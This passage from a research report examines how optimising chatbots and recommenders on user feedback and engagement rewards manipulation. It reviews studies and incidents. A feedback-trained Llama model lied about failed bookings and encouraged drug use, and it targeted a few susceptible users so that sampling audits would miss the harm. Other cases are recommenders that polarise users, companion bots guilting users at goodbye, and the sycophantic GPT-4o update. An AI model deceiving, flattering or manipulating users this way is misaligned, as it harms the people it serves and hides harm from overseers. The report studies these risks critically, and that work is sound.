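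### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied more serious harm. They trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings, and within a few rounds it had learned harmful ways to please users in all of them:

- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users to give in to violence, theft or drug use.
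- When a booking failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or steered the user away from making one.
- When users were unsure about something risky, such as gambling, it played down the dangers.
- In political conversations, it strongly agreed with extreme views.

Myopic training would clearly remove the reward for only one of these. In the third setting, the simulated users enjoyed the risky activity and gave higher ratings later in the conversation, so the incentive depended on credit from a later turn. The therapy and political conversations had only one reply. A lie about a booking also earned a good rating immediately, because the user couldn't see the error.

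When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting would reward harmful replies, the chatbot also learned to identify them from their profiles and give them harmful replies, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. Targeting users this way can increase its reward. Suppose a harmful reply earns 10 from a susceptible user and 1 from anyone else, while a good reply earns 5 from both. A chatbot that can't tell users apart earns an average of 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.18 from harmful replies and 5 from good ones, so it learns to give good replies. If it can tell them apart, it earns 10 from the susceptible users and 5 from the rest, or 5.1 on average.

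Most of the reward in this example is legitimate, and only 0.1 of it comes from influence. Overall satisfaction would rise by 2%, and a company that checked a random sample of conversations would find harm in one out of 50. The size of the gain from influence is therefore a poor measure of the harm to the people involved.

In another version, the chatbot still targeted susceptible users when the profiles were hidden. All users began with identical messages, so it could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, it learned to target users who liked red.

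Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. They saw no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps, but training was too unstable to show whether longer horizons are safe. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

Other safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot learned to discourage people from booking instead of lying to them. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change. All these users were simulated, but in 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering GPT-4o update that real people were using.

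### Comparisons at larger scale

None of these studies used a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to compare ordinary RL with an objective that removes the influence incentive. Lang and colleagues used models with at most 3 billion parameters, the models trained by Wu and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues had up to 8 billion, and Williams and colleagues repeated their main result on one with 27 billion. The MONA experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller, faster version of Google's leading model in 2024. It is unclear whether anyone has published a frontier-scale comparison, and a company could have run one privately.

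The gain from long-horizon training could depend heavily on model size. In the teaching experiment, multi-turn RLHF had a much bigger advantage with the larger of the two models. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a larger model may be better at both teaching and impressing a judge. To separate those two abilities, a developer would have to train the same model with each objective and test both versions on a measure whose scoring neither could influence, such as a pupil's results in an independent exam.

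## How much long-horizon optimisation gains in recommender systems

Recommender companies have run large comparisons of a kind missing for language models. They can give some users one ranking and the rest another, then follow both groups for weeks. But they measure success in listening time, watch time or visits, and a system can raise all of these by changing what people like.

### From the next click to the next two months

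Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe two ways in which the audio service Spotify has chosen podcasts to recommend. The older system picks the show that a person is most likely to try immediately. The newer one multiplies that probability by the number of days on which the person is likely to listen to the show:

score = P(listen now) × (1 + expected number of later listening days)

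The later days run to the end of a 60-day window. Suppose a listener has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would then return to it on 2 days, and a 6% chance of trying a history series and would then return to it on 9 days. The older system compares 0.10 with 0.06 and recommends the interviews. The newer one multiplies each chance by the total number of listening days, including the first, so it compares 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 with 0.06 × 10 = 0.60 and recommends the history series.

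The listener might return because the series already suited them, or because the early episodes gave them a new taste for history. The newer, long-horizon score counts both, so it includes a reward for changing what people like. A system that maximises the next click can change tastes too, but its objective doesn't reward the listening that follows.

Spotify's version contains only part of this incentive. It assumes that recommending one show doesn't affect listening to others, so it doesn't reward making someone more interested in podcasts in general. Maystre and colleagues made this simplification because listening habits are so noisy. They compare estimating one recommendation's effect on months of listening to estimating one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. In their illustrative tests, a more general method needed up to 120,000 times as much data as the simplified one.

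Other recommenders trained with RL have much shorter horizons. Maystre and colleagues cite two with discount factors (γ) of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation. By the usual rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ), their horizons are about 2 and 10 recommendations, which is too short to reward most slow changes in taste.

### Tests on real users

Two other companies have published live tests of long-horizon systems. Ie, Jain and colleagues tested a method called SlateQ on YouTube's home page (*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, 2019). Cai, Zuo and colleagues tested another system on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app (*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, 2023).

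| Platform | Long-horizon system | Compared with | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify, home-screen banner | Ranks shows by expected listening days | Ranking by chance of an immediate listen | One recommendation, followed for 60 days | 81% more minutes with the recommended show |
| Spotify, podcast shelf | The same | The same | Nine weeks | 1.7% more podcast minutes in week 8 |
| YouTube, home page | Ranks videos by engagement over this and later visits | Ranking by immediate engagement | Three weeks | A significant rise in engagement, plotted without a stated figure |
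| Kuaishou | Sets ranking weights to bring users back sooner | An automatic search for good ranking weights | Over 100 days | 0.45% more app openings, 0.2% more daily users |

The 81% figure is much less impressive than it looks because it leaves out the 37% of users for whom every method in the test chose the same show. It also counts only listening to the recommended show, so a listener who gave up another podcast for it would count as a gain. Fewer people tried the recommended show than under the older system, but those who did came back more often.

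The shelf test measured all podcast listening, so the 1.7% is a better estimate of what Spotify gained. The change affected only one row of recommendations on the home screen. The share of users who found a show they kept listening to rose by 5.4%. The gain in listening took weeks to build up, and Maystre and colleagues warn that a short test could severely underestimate it.

YouTube's test is the cleanest comparison of horizons because the two rankers used the same network design and user information, and differed only in whether they estimated immediate or long-term engagement. Ie and colleagues also ran simulations in which every item had a known quality. In one, a short-horizon system raised engagement by 2.3% over random recommendations, while the long-horizon system, SlateQ, raised it by 4.3% and also recommended better items. A longer horizon can therefore raise engagement by improving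 the service.

None of the published live tests of YouTube's other well-known system, the REINFORCE recommender that Branwen cited, measured the benefit of looking further ahead, because they all compared versions of the RL system with each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists these tests. The largest gain in viewing time was 0.85%, which came from a correction for recommending several videos at once.

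Kuaishou's result combines the effects of a longer horizon and a better algorithm. The system sets eight weights that determine how much a video's rank depends on predicted watch time, likes and so on. The system it was tested against also searched for good weights, but by a different method. Cai and colleagues separated the two effects in a simulator built from real viewing data. In the simulator, counting later visits as well as the next one shortened the average gap between visits by 2%, from 2.001 to 1.961 days. Their other improvements to the algorithm had a larger effect, shortening the gap further to 1.892 days.

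With the 60-day method, Spotify had to wait two months to learn whether a new show kept its listeners. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a system that instead updates its estimate as early evidence arrives. Spotify tested the system for two months on hundreds of millions of users and then adopted it for podcast recommendations.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) addresses a problem that arises because companies usually train a new recommender on records of what users did under an old one. To correct for this, the algorithm divides the probability that the new system would make each recommendation by the probability that the old one would, then multiplies these ratios across steps. If each ratio is 1.2, the product is about 6 after ten steps and 237 after thirty, so a few unusual sessions can dominate training.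 Looking further ahead therefore makes the training signal noisier, and limiting the noise introduces other errors. YouTube's REINFORCE system capped its correction weights at about 20, and raising the cap to about 148 cut viewing time by 0.52%.

### Why a fraction of a percent matters

These gains are small for each user but large for the company. *KuaiFormer* (2024) reports that Kuaishou has 400 million daily users. At that size, 0.2% more daily users means 800,000 more people. If each user watched for an hour a day, a 0.1% increase in watch time would add 400,000 hours a day.

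Large samples also let companies detect very small changes. Cai and colleagues treat a 0.1% rise in daily users, or a 0.01% improvement in how many users return, as statistically significant. The *KuaiFormer* model, which finds candidate videos for the ranking system, raised watch time by 0.13% to 0.41% in Kuaishou's three largest settings. This was among the company's most significant experiments of its kind in 2024. The retention system's gains are of similar size, though in different measures, so giving them up could hurt Kuaishou about as much as losing one of its better engineering projects.

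### Simulated users whose tastes are known

A simulation can show more than engagement figures can, because the researchers know what each simulated user likes. In their recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues represented tastes as directions on a circle. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected the system to serve well, while giving some weight to their current tastes. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

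The researchers compared short-horizon and long-horizon systems, with and without a penalty for moving people's tastes away from either of two baselines: their initial tastes, or the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They scored the content people chose by their tastes at the time and by each baseline.

| Recommender | Engagement, by tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
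|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but the content was worth almost nothing when judged by people's initial tastes. The penalty cut the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, to about 8% below the ordinary short-horizon system's, which would be a serious loss for a company that looked only at engagement. It also made the content much better by people's initial tastes.

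A real company would have to estimate tastes from clicks. When Carroll and colleagues trained both long-horizon systems on a user model learned from simulated clicks, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48. The learned model overestimated the value of the unpenalised system's content when judged by users' initial tastes, giving −0.80 when the true value was −1.24. It still ranked the two systems correctly.

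Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which RL's incentive to change users' tastes would affect its behaviour. Their results show that the penalty can work but can also substantially reduce performance. The 30% figure is not a forecast for Spotify or YouTube.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a system that made 30 political recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 10% for the other two sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles later, a simplified version of an effect reported among social media users.

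Suppose one right-wing article raises this user's later chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 2 percentage points. Showing it loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks now and gains 0.02 with each later left-wing recommendation, so it increases total clicks if more than 15 such recommendations follow. A system with a discount factor of zero would never show the article, because it gives later clicks no weight.

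The long-horizon system learned this strategy. It first showed centrist and left-wing articles to identify left-wing users, then showed those users mostly right-wing articles, and switched to left-wing ones for the second half of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It followed the preferences of centrists, whose tastes it couldn't usefully change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the strategy earned little more reward than a crude rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the source that has earned the most clicks. The rule's random recommendations would also have polarised some users by chance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of influence. But it suggests that an RL system may settle on manipulation even when a much less manipulative policy would do nearly as well.

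Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that several remedies for reward tampering don't work for recommenders. The remedies protect the rule that turns outcomes into rewards, but a recommender can leave that rule alone and change the person whose clicks it counts. Some of them also require that people's hidden preferences have no effect on what the system observes, and clicks are useful because they reflect those preferences. A current-reward design could score each recommendation by a fixed model of the user's tastes, but it would risk reward lock-in when those tastes changed for reasons unrelated to its recommendations.

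### Short-horizon systems that learn influence anyway

Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't always remove the incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed this with an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
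| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more now, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1, so a truly myopic agent should defect. Cooperation here stands for giving up immediate reward to get more later, such as by showing someone an unwelcome article to change their tastes.

Agents trained only with policy gradients and a discount factor of zero almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% of agents with copies of the best. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 0 per step and one that keeps defecting earns −0.5, so the outer loop favours cooperators. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate even though each was still individually trained only on immediate reward.

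Q-learning sometimes failed even without an outer loop. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −0.5 when it defects, so cooperation can look at least as good as defection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect of the outer loop in a simulated news recommender. Showing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how well the articles suited them. The outer loop, population-based training, made the systems more accurate at predicting clicks, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users more quickly. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

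The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any investment a learner makes in the future benefits another learner. In the simple tests, it brought cooperation back to near its original level, although up to 20% remained in some small populations. It didn't work well in the news recommender.

Context swapping requires many learners and separate environments. A company would have to keep moving groups of users between recommenders and keep the groups from affecting one another. The method failed to control the drift in the news simulation, so any accuracy it lost there wouldn't show how much performance is lost when the incentive is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested counterfactual scoring on a similar selection process, where it slowed the drift and added less than 15% to training time.

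Companies could create such an outer loop without noticing. Suppose engineers build twenty next-click recommenders and keep the one whose users watch the most after a month. A recommender that happens to make users easier to please is more likely to be kept, even though its own training never counted later viewing. A production system chosen this way may already benefit from influencing users, and a test of a long-horizon system against it would not measure that benefit.

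### How far a firm can move its users

The gain from influence also depends on how much a firm can change people's behaviour. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure that doesn't require knowing what the firm is trying to achieve. First choose a behaviour, such as the minutes of news a person watches each day. Let z(u) be the present behaviour of user u, and z_f(u) what it would be if the firm adopted a different system f. Performative power is then

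P = the largest value, over every f the firm could adopt, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u)

If the most influential system available would change half the users' viewing by 10 minutes and leave the rest alone, P is 5 minutes.

Hardt and colleagues use this to separate learning from steering. A firm that only learns picks the best predictor for people as they are now, while one that steers also considers how its choice will change them, and may prefer a system that makes them more predictable.

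For example, suppose half a platform's viewers watch 20 minutes of news a day and half watch 40, and the platform can't tell them apart. It predicts 30 minutes for everyone and is wrong by 10 minutes on average. Suppose it can also change anyone's viewing by at most 4 minutes. It promotes a half-hour bulletin, which draws the light viewers up to 24 minutes and the heavy viewers down to 36. The same prediction is now wrong by only 6 minutes, although the platform has learned nothing about any viewer.

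Performative power limits this gain. Let L be the most that the firm's loss can change when behaviour changes by one unit. In the example, L is 1, because one minute of viewing changes the error by at most one minute. Changing people's behaviour can lower the loss of the best steering system by at most L × P. It can also raise the loss of the system that only learned, again by at most L × P. The advantage of steering is therefore at most

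2 × L × P = 2 × 1 × 4 = 8 minutes

The platform reduced its error by 4 minutes. If each minute of error costs it a tenth of a cent per viewer per day, steering is worth 0.4 cents and can't be worth more than 0.8. With 100 million viewers, 0.4 cents comes to 400,000 dollars a day. If viewers had good alternatives and would tolerate a change of only 1 minute, the limit would fall to 0.2 cents. In the market model that Hardt and colleagues study, personalisation increases performative power and competition reduces it, possibly to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes.

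The measure covers both welcome and harmful changes. Because it is an average, it can also hide serious harm to a few people, such as the users the therapy chatbot singled out in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that investigators can apply the measure to changes a platform has already made as well as to ones it might make. Any single change gives a minimum value for P, because P refers to the most influential change available. In the shelf test, one row of recommendations raised average podcast listening by 1.7%, so Spotify's power over podcast listening was at least that large. The test does not show whether people listened more because their tastes changed or because the recommendations were better.

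### How much of the gain is influence?

Much of Spotify's 1.7% gain probably came from serving listeners better. The system used people's tastes when they first tried a show to predict how long they would keep listening. Its predictions were almost exactly right in the banner test, as we would expect if it mainly matched people with shows that already suited them. But a new daily habit also changes the person, and the test didn't measure whether listeners were glad of that change.

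Kuaishou's 0.45% is harder to interpret because the gap between visits would shorten whether people came back for better videos or found it harder to stay away.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition would, in principle, settle whether a recommender exploits user tampering. A recommender does so if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change preferences. Researchers can simulate such a world, but no company can keep its real users' preferences from changing.

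A company could partly answer this by giving both groups the same recommendations for a month after a test. If the difference in listening disappeared, the long-horizon system had probably just made better choices each day. If it persisted, people had acquired new tastes or habits, and the company could ask them whether they welcomed the change.

The live results don't include such a check, so we can't attribute any definite share of the measured gains to influence. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the longer horizon raised engagement by 1.78 points but lowered the content's value, judged by users' initial tastes, by 2.07. By that standard, the whole gain came from changing people, but the simulation was built to make this possible. If Spotify went back to ranking by the next listen, it would lose about 1.7% of its podcast minutes, and some users would miss shows they would have been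 glad to find.

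## Whether companies can afford the gap

Spotify could probably survive losing 1.7% of its podcast minutes. But a company might not choose such a loss, because the people deciding between two versions of a product can see that one keeps more users but usually can't see why. OpenAI and Facebook have both faced this choice, and fairly detailed public records show what they did.

### How user numbers reach a launch decision

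OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people get done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return each day, week or month, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people may also return because a chatbot flatters them or keeps them company, and the return rate alone doesn't show why they return.

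OpenAI did not always pay attention to such figures. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that when the company hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023, some of its researchers couldn't see why it mattered how many people used their work. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure. In a later post about its business, OpenAI described a cycle in which better models bring wider adoption, adoption brings revenue, and revenue pays for more computing power.

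If a company launches whichever version of a chatbot brings users back most often, that choice acts as an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. It can favour versions that influence users, even when each version's training is myopic and never uses the return rate as a reward. A developer that adopts a safer training objective would therefore also have to change how it chooses which version to launch.

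### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, and OpenAI updated it regularly. For each update, the company tested many small changes separately, combined them in one model, and trained it with RL on several reward signals, such as whether replies were correct, safe and well liked. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory.

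Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 3 points higher than a flattering one on the main reward, but 5 points lower on users' ratings. If ratings have half the weight of the main reward, the candid reply scores higher overall by 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 points. If their weight rises to 0.7, the flattering reply scores higher by 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 points.

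OpenAI then picked the handful of candidates that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave them to a small share of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise of users.

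OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. It therefore had to weigh favourable figures against the impressions of some expert testers, and it went with the figures. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

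The rollback did not remove the problem completely. It restored GG, a version from late March, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when user tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its review, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. These checks on finished models can stop a flattering version from reaching the public, but training may still reward flattery and produce another one.

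The company also reconsidered the rewards. In its first explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves. In August it said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. A thumbs-up rates one reply, so the added reward was close to myopic, and judging usefulness over a longer period could well have shown that the flattery was unhelpful. Liang and colleagues found something similar with their shopping assistant. But if the company measured long-term usefulness by whether people were still using ChatGPT a month later, a model could also gain by making them dependent on it.

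Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper said how much HH raised the return rate. The harm is hard to measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, but those cases span a much longer period than the few days when HH was in use. Several families have sued OpenAI. The company and others say it is still unclear how much AI contributes to such crises.

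### When rivals catch up

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less likely to agree with users and challenged delusional ideas. Many users found it cold, and some said they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The Information dates a slowdown in ChatGPT's growth to this release. OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but had only 910 million early the following year. Its leaders told investors that growth recovered after two updates, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had warmer personalities. It is unclear how much of the 90 million shortfall came from making the chatbot less flattering, because users had also complained that GPT-5 was a smaller advance than they expected, and the updates were also better at office work. Competition had grown too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports*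 (2026) says that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground among businesses and programmers.

The slowdown looked urgent inside the company. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that they faced the greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One of his goals was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. For comparison, a long-horizon ranking system raised Kuaishou's daily users by 0.2%.

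In December Altman went further and declared a "code red", which put improving ChatGPT ahead of side projects. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that his memo asked for "better use of user signals", which include the kind of one-click feedback that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on this feedback. Someone who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that the training had earlier produced a rise in daily users that was "like a 'wow' bump" rather than a small statistical blip.

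*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a longer version of an article first published in the Wall Street Journal, describes how ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side, millions of times a day, and how OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this signal did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between the replies of two models. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

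This is the closest any public account comes to separating what users like from what a model can do. Part of the gain may still have been legitimate. People who want help drafting an email may have good reasons to prefer a clear and friendly reply, and a science test wouldn't detect that improvement. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback against expert review and safety tests, and that it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

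Another of its responses was to let users choose the chatbot's tone. Fortune (2026) reported that users of the newer models can select a friendly tone and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. A warm tone is easier to defend when the user chose it than when it emerged through trial and error in training. But a user who asks for warmth hasn't asked to be told that a bad plan is good, and a company has to offer warmth without false praise when both raise its ratings.

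### What manipulation adds to a companion chatbot

Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, give a more direct measure of what a company can gain. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations with each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something exciting to come. The sixth app, a wellbeing service run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

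To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye, and then leave or keep talking as they wished. In the control group, the chatbot simply wished them well.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Further messages sent | Further time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
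| Pretends to hold the user back by the arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

The hint kept people writing by making them curious, and the more forceful replies did so partly by making them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment explained none of the increase. Among the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three quarters said again that they wanted to leave. We can therefore be much more confident that influence caused this extra engagement than that it caused any share of Spotify's or Kuaishou's gains.

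The hint added 82 seconds to a 15-minute conversation, or about 9%. In the real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, people said goodbye in only about 12% to 23%, depending on the service, so using the hint after every farewell would lengthen 15-minute conversations by an average of only about 1% to 2%. This estimate is rough because the participants were paid volunteers who had only just met the chatbot, and regular users might learn to ignore the hint.

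In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale of 0 to 100. The neutral reply scored 46, the arm-grabbing reply 74 and the plea 70. The hint scored 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. If people act as they predict, clumsy manipulation will drive customers away, but hints, the most effective kind, may not.

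The audit can't show whether designers wrote these habits into the characters or training produced them. If training produced them, the length of its horizon matters, because the benefit of the hint comes from messages sent after it. A companion company that stopped rewarding those later messages might give up something like the 1% to 2% above, along with any legitimate gains from planning whole conversations.

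### When Facebook accepted less engagement

Facebook has given up more than that. Facebook (2018) announced that changes it made in the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut the time people spent on it by roughly 50 million hours a day. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the fall at about 5% on the *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*. With 1.4 billion daily users, that is about two minutes per user per day.

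The BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* shows that this happened before the better-known change of January 2018, which put posts from friends and family above those from brands and publishers. Quartz reported that Facebook expected that change to reduce engagement again.

The company's financial results for the quarter still beat expectations. In Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*, an analyst pointed out that average revenue per ad had risen a lot. Losing 5% of viewing time therefore doesn't have to reduce revenue by 5%, especially if the lost minutes were worth little to advertisers. Daily users in the United States and Canada fell for the first time in the company's history, but total daily users rose 14% over the year.

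Facebook was less willing to give up engagement in 2020. Its staff trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and moved those posts down the feed. People saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often, and its executives watched the number of visits closely. According to Gizmodo, the company then adopted a milder version that had less effect on visits and time spent.

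Around the US election that year, Facebook also temporarily gave more weight to the quality of news sources. Employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay. According to The New York Times' *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020), an executive told reporters that Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

Facebook kept rewarding its system for engagement in all of these cases and only adjusted what the system showed. The cases are still evidence of how much a company will sacrifice, and they suggest that this depends on which metric falls. Facebook was prepared to lose viewing time while revenue was growing, but it backed off when people visited less often. Visits are a sign of habit, and a company may reasonably fear that users who lose the habit won't regain it. This is a problem for the designs in this report, because influencing habits is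 also how a long-horizon system can gain most.

### A break-even calculation

A fine could change what a company is willing to lose. The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI, with a maximum fine for a large company of 7% of its worldwide annual turnover (or 35 million euros, if that is more). Suppose a company would lose 2% of its revenue by removing the influence incentive, and that p is the chance in any year of receiving the maximum fine if it doesn't. The safer design pays for itself if

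p × 7% > 2%

which means that p must be more than 2/7, or about 29%. At a yearly chance of 10%, the company expects to lose 0.7% of turnover in fines, so it is 1.3% better off taking the risk.

Two changes to the assumptions would make the safer design more attractive. The company could change its product in Europe alone, while the fine would still depend on worldwide turnover. If Europe provides a quarter of its revenue, the loss shrinks to 0.5% and the break-even threshold to about 7%. Profit may also fall less than revenue, because a chatbot that people use less needs less computing power. If this saves half of the 2%, the threshold for a company that makes the change everywhere is about 14%.

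Other changes weaken the financial case for a safer training objective. Regulators seldom have to impose the maximum, and if the likely fine is only 1% of turnover, avoiding one every year wouldn't justify losing 2%. The safer objective may also remove only part of the risk, since a myopic chatbot can still deceive someone within one reply. If it reduces the yearly chance of a fine from 40% to 20%, the expected saving is 1.4% of turnover, still less than the 2% cost.

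The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost trust and the possibility that regulators order a product off the market. It also leaves out the effects of competition over time. A company that loses 2% of its users to a competitor this year may lose more next year, because the competitor can spend the extra income on a better product. Most importantly, the calculation includes harm to users only to the extent that someone makes the company pay for it. An objective that costs a company 2% and spares its users much greater harm is still worth having, but the company needs a reason other than profit to adopt it.

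### Rules that bind competitors too

If every company had to give up the same gains, none would lose customers to a less scrupulous rival. Existing laws only partly require this. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. A recommender that slowly shifts someone's taste towards whatever is easiest to serve might never meet the conditions for a ban. Compliance also depends on what a system does to people, not how its developer trained it, so a company that trains with a safe objective still has to prove that its product is safe.

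Laws on companion chatbots mostly deal with disclosure and emergencies. New York and California require operators to have procedures for users who mention suicide, and to remind some or all users at intervals that they are talking to a machine. An early draft of California's law would also have restricted features that encourage excessive engagement. That provision was the most relevant to training incentives, but legislators removed it.

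Laws on "addictive feeds" regulate more of the ranking system. Acts that both states passed in 2024 restrict feeds ranked from a minor's personal data unless a parent agrees. The restriction removes the opportunity for personalised influence, but also most of the benefit of personalised recommendations. This trade-off resembles that of the cautious objectives Carroll and colleagues examined, which avoid bad influence by giving up much of the good influence too.

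In China, for example, new restrictions on AI services that imitate human relationships affected several competitors at once when they took effect in July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two large rivals were withdrawing similar features together. Because both were doing so, neither had to worry about losing its users to the other.

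Enforcement would be easier if outsiders could check for influence. De Freitas and colleagues checked replies to farewells without the companies' help, and the two people who classified the replies nearly always agreed. An auditor could repeat that test every few months at little expense. Slower influence would be much harder to detect from outside, because an auditor would need to know which user signals feed the reward, how far into the future they are measured, and how much weight the company gives to return rates when it chooses a version to launch.

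AI companies have recently agreed to more outside scrutiny. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting independent evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that no court can enforce. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

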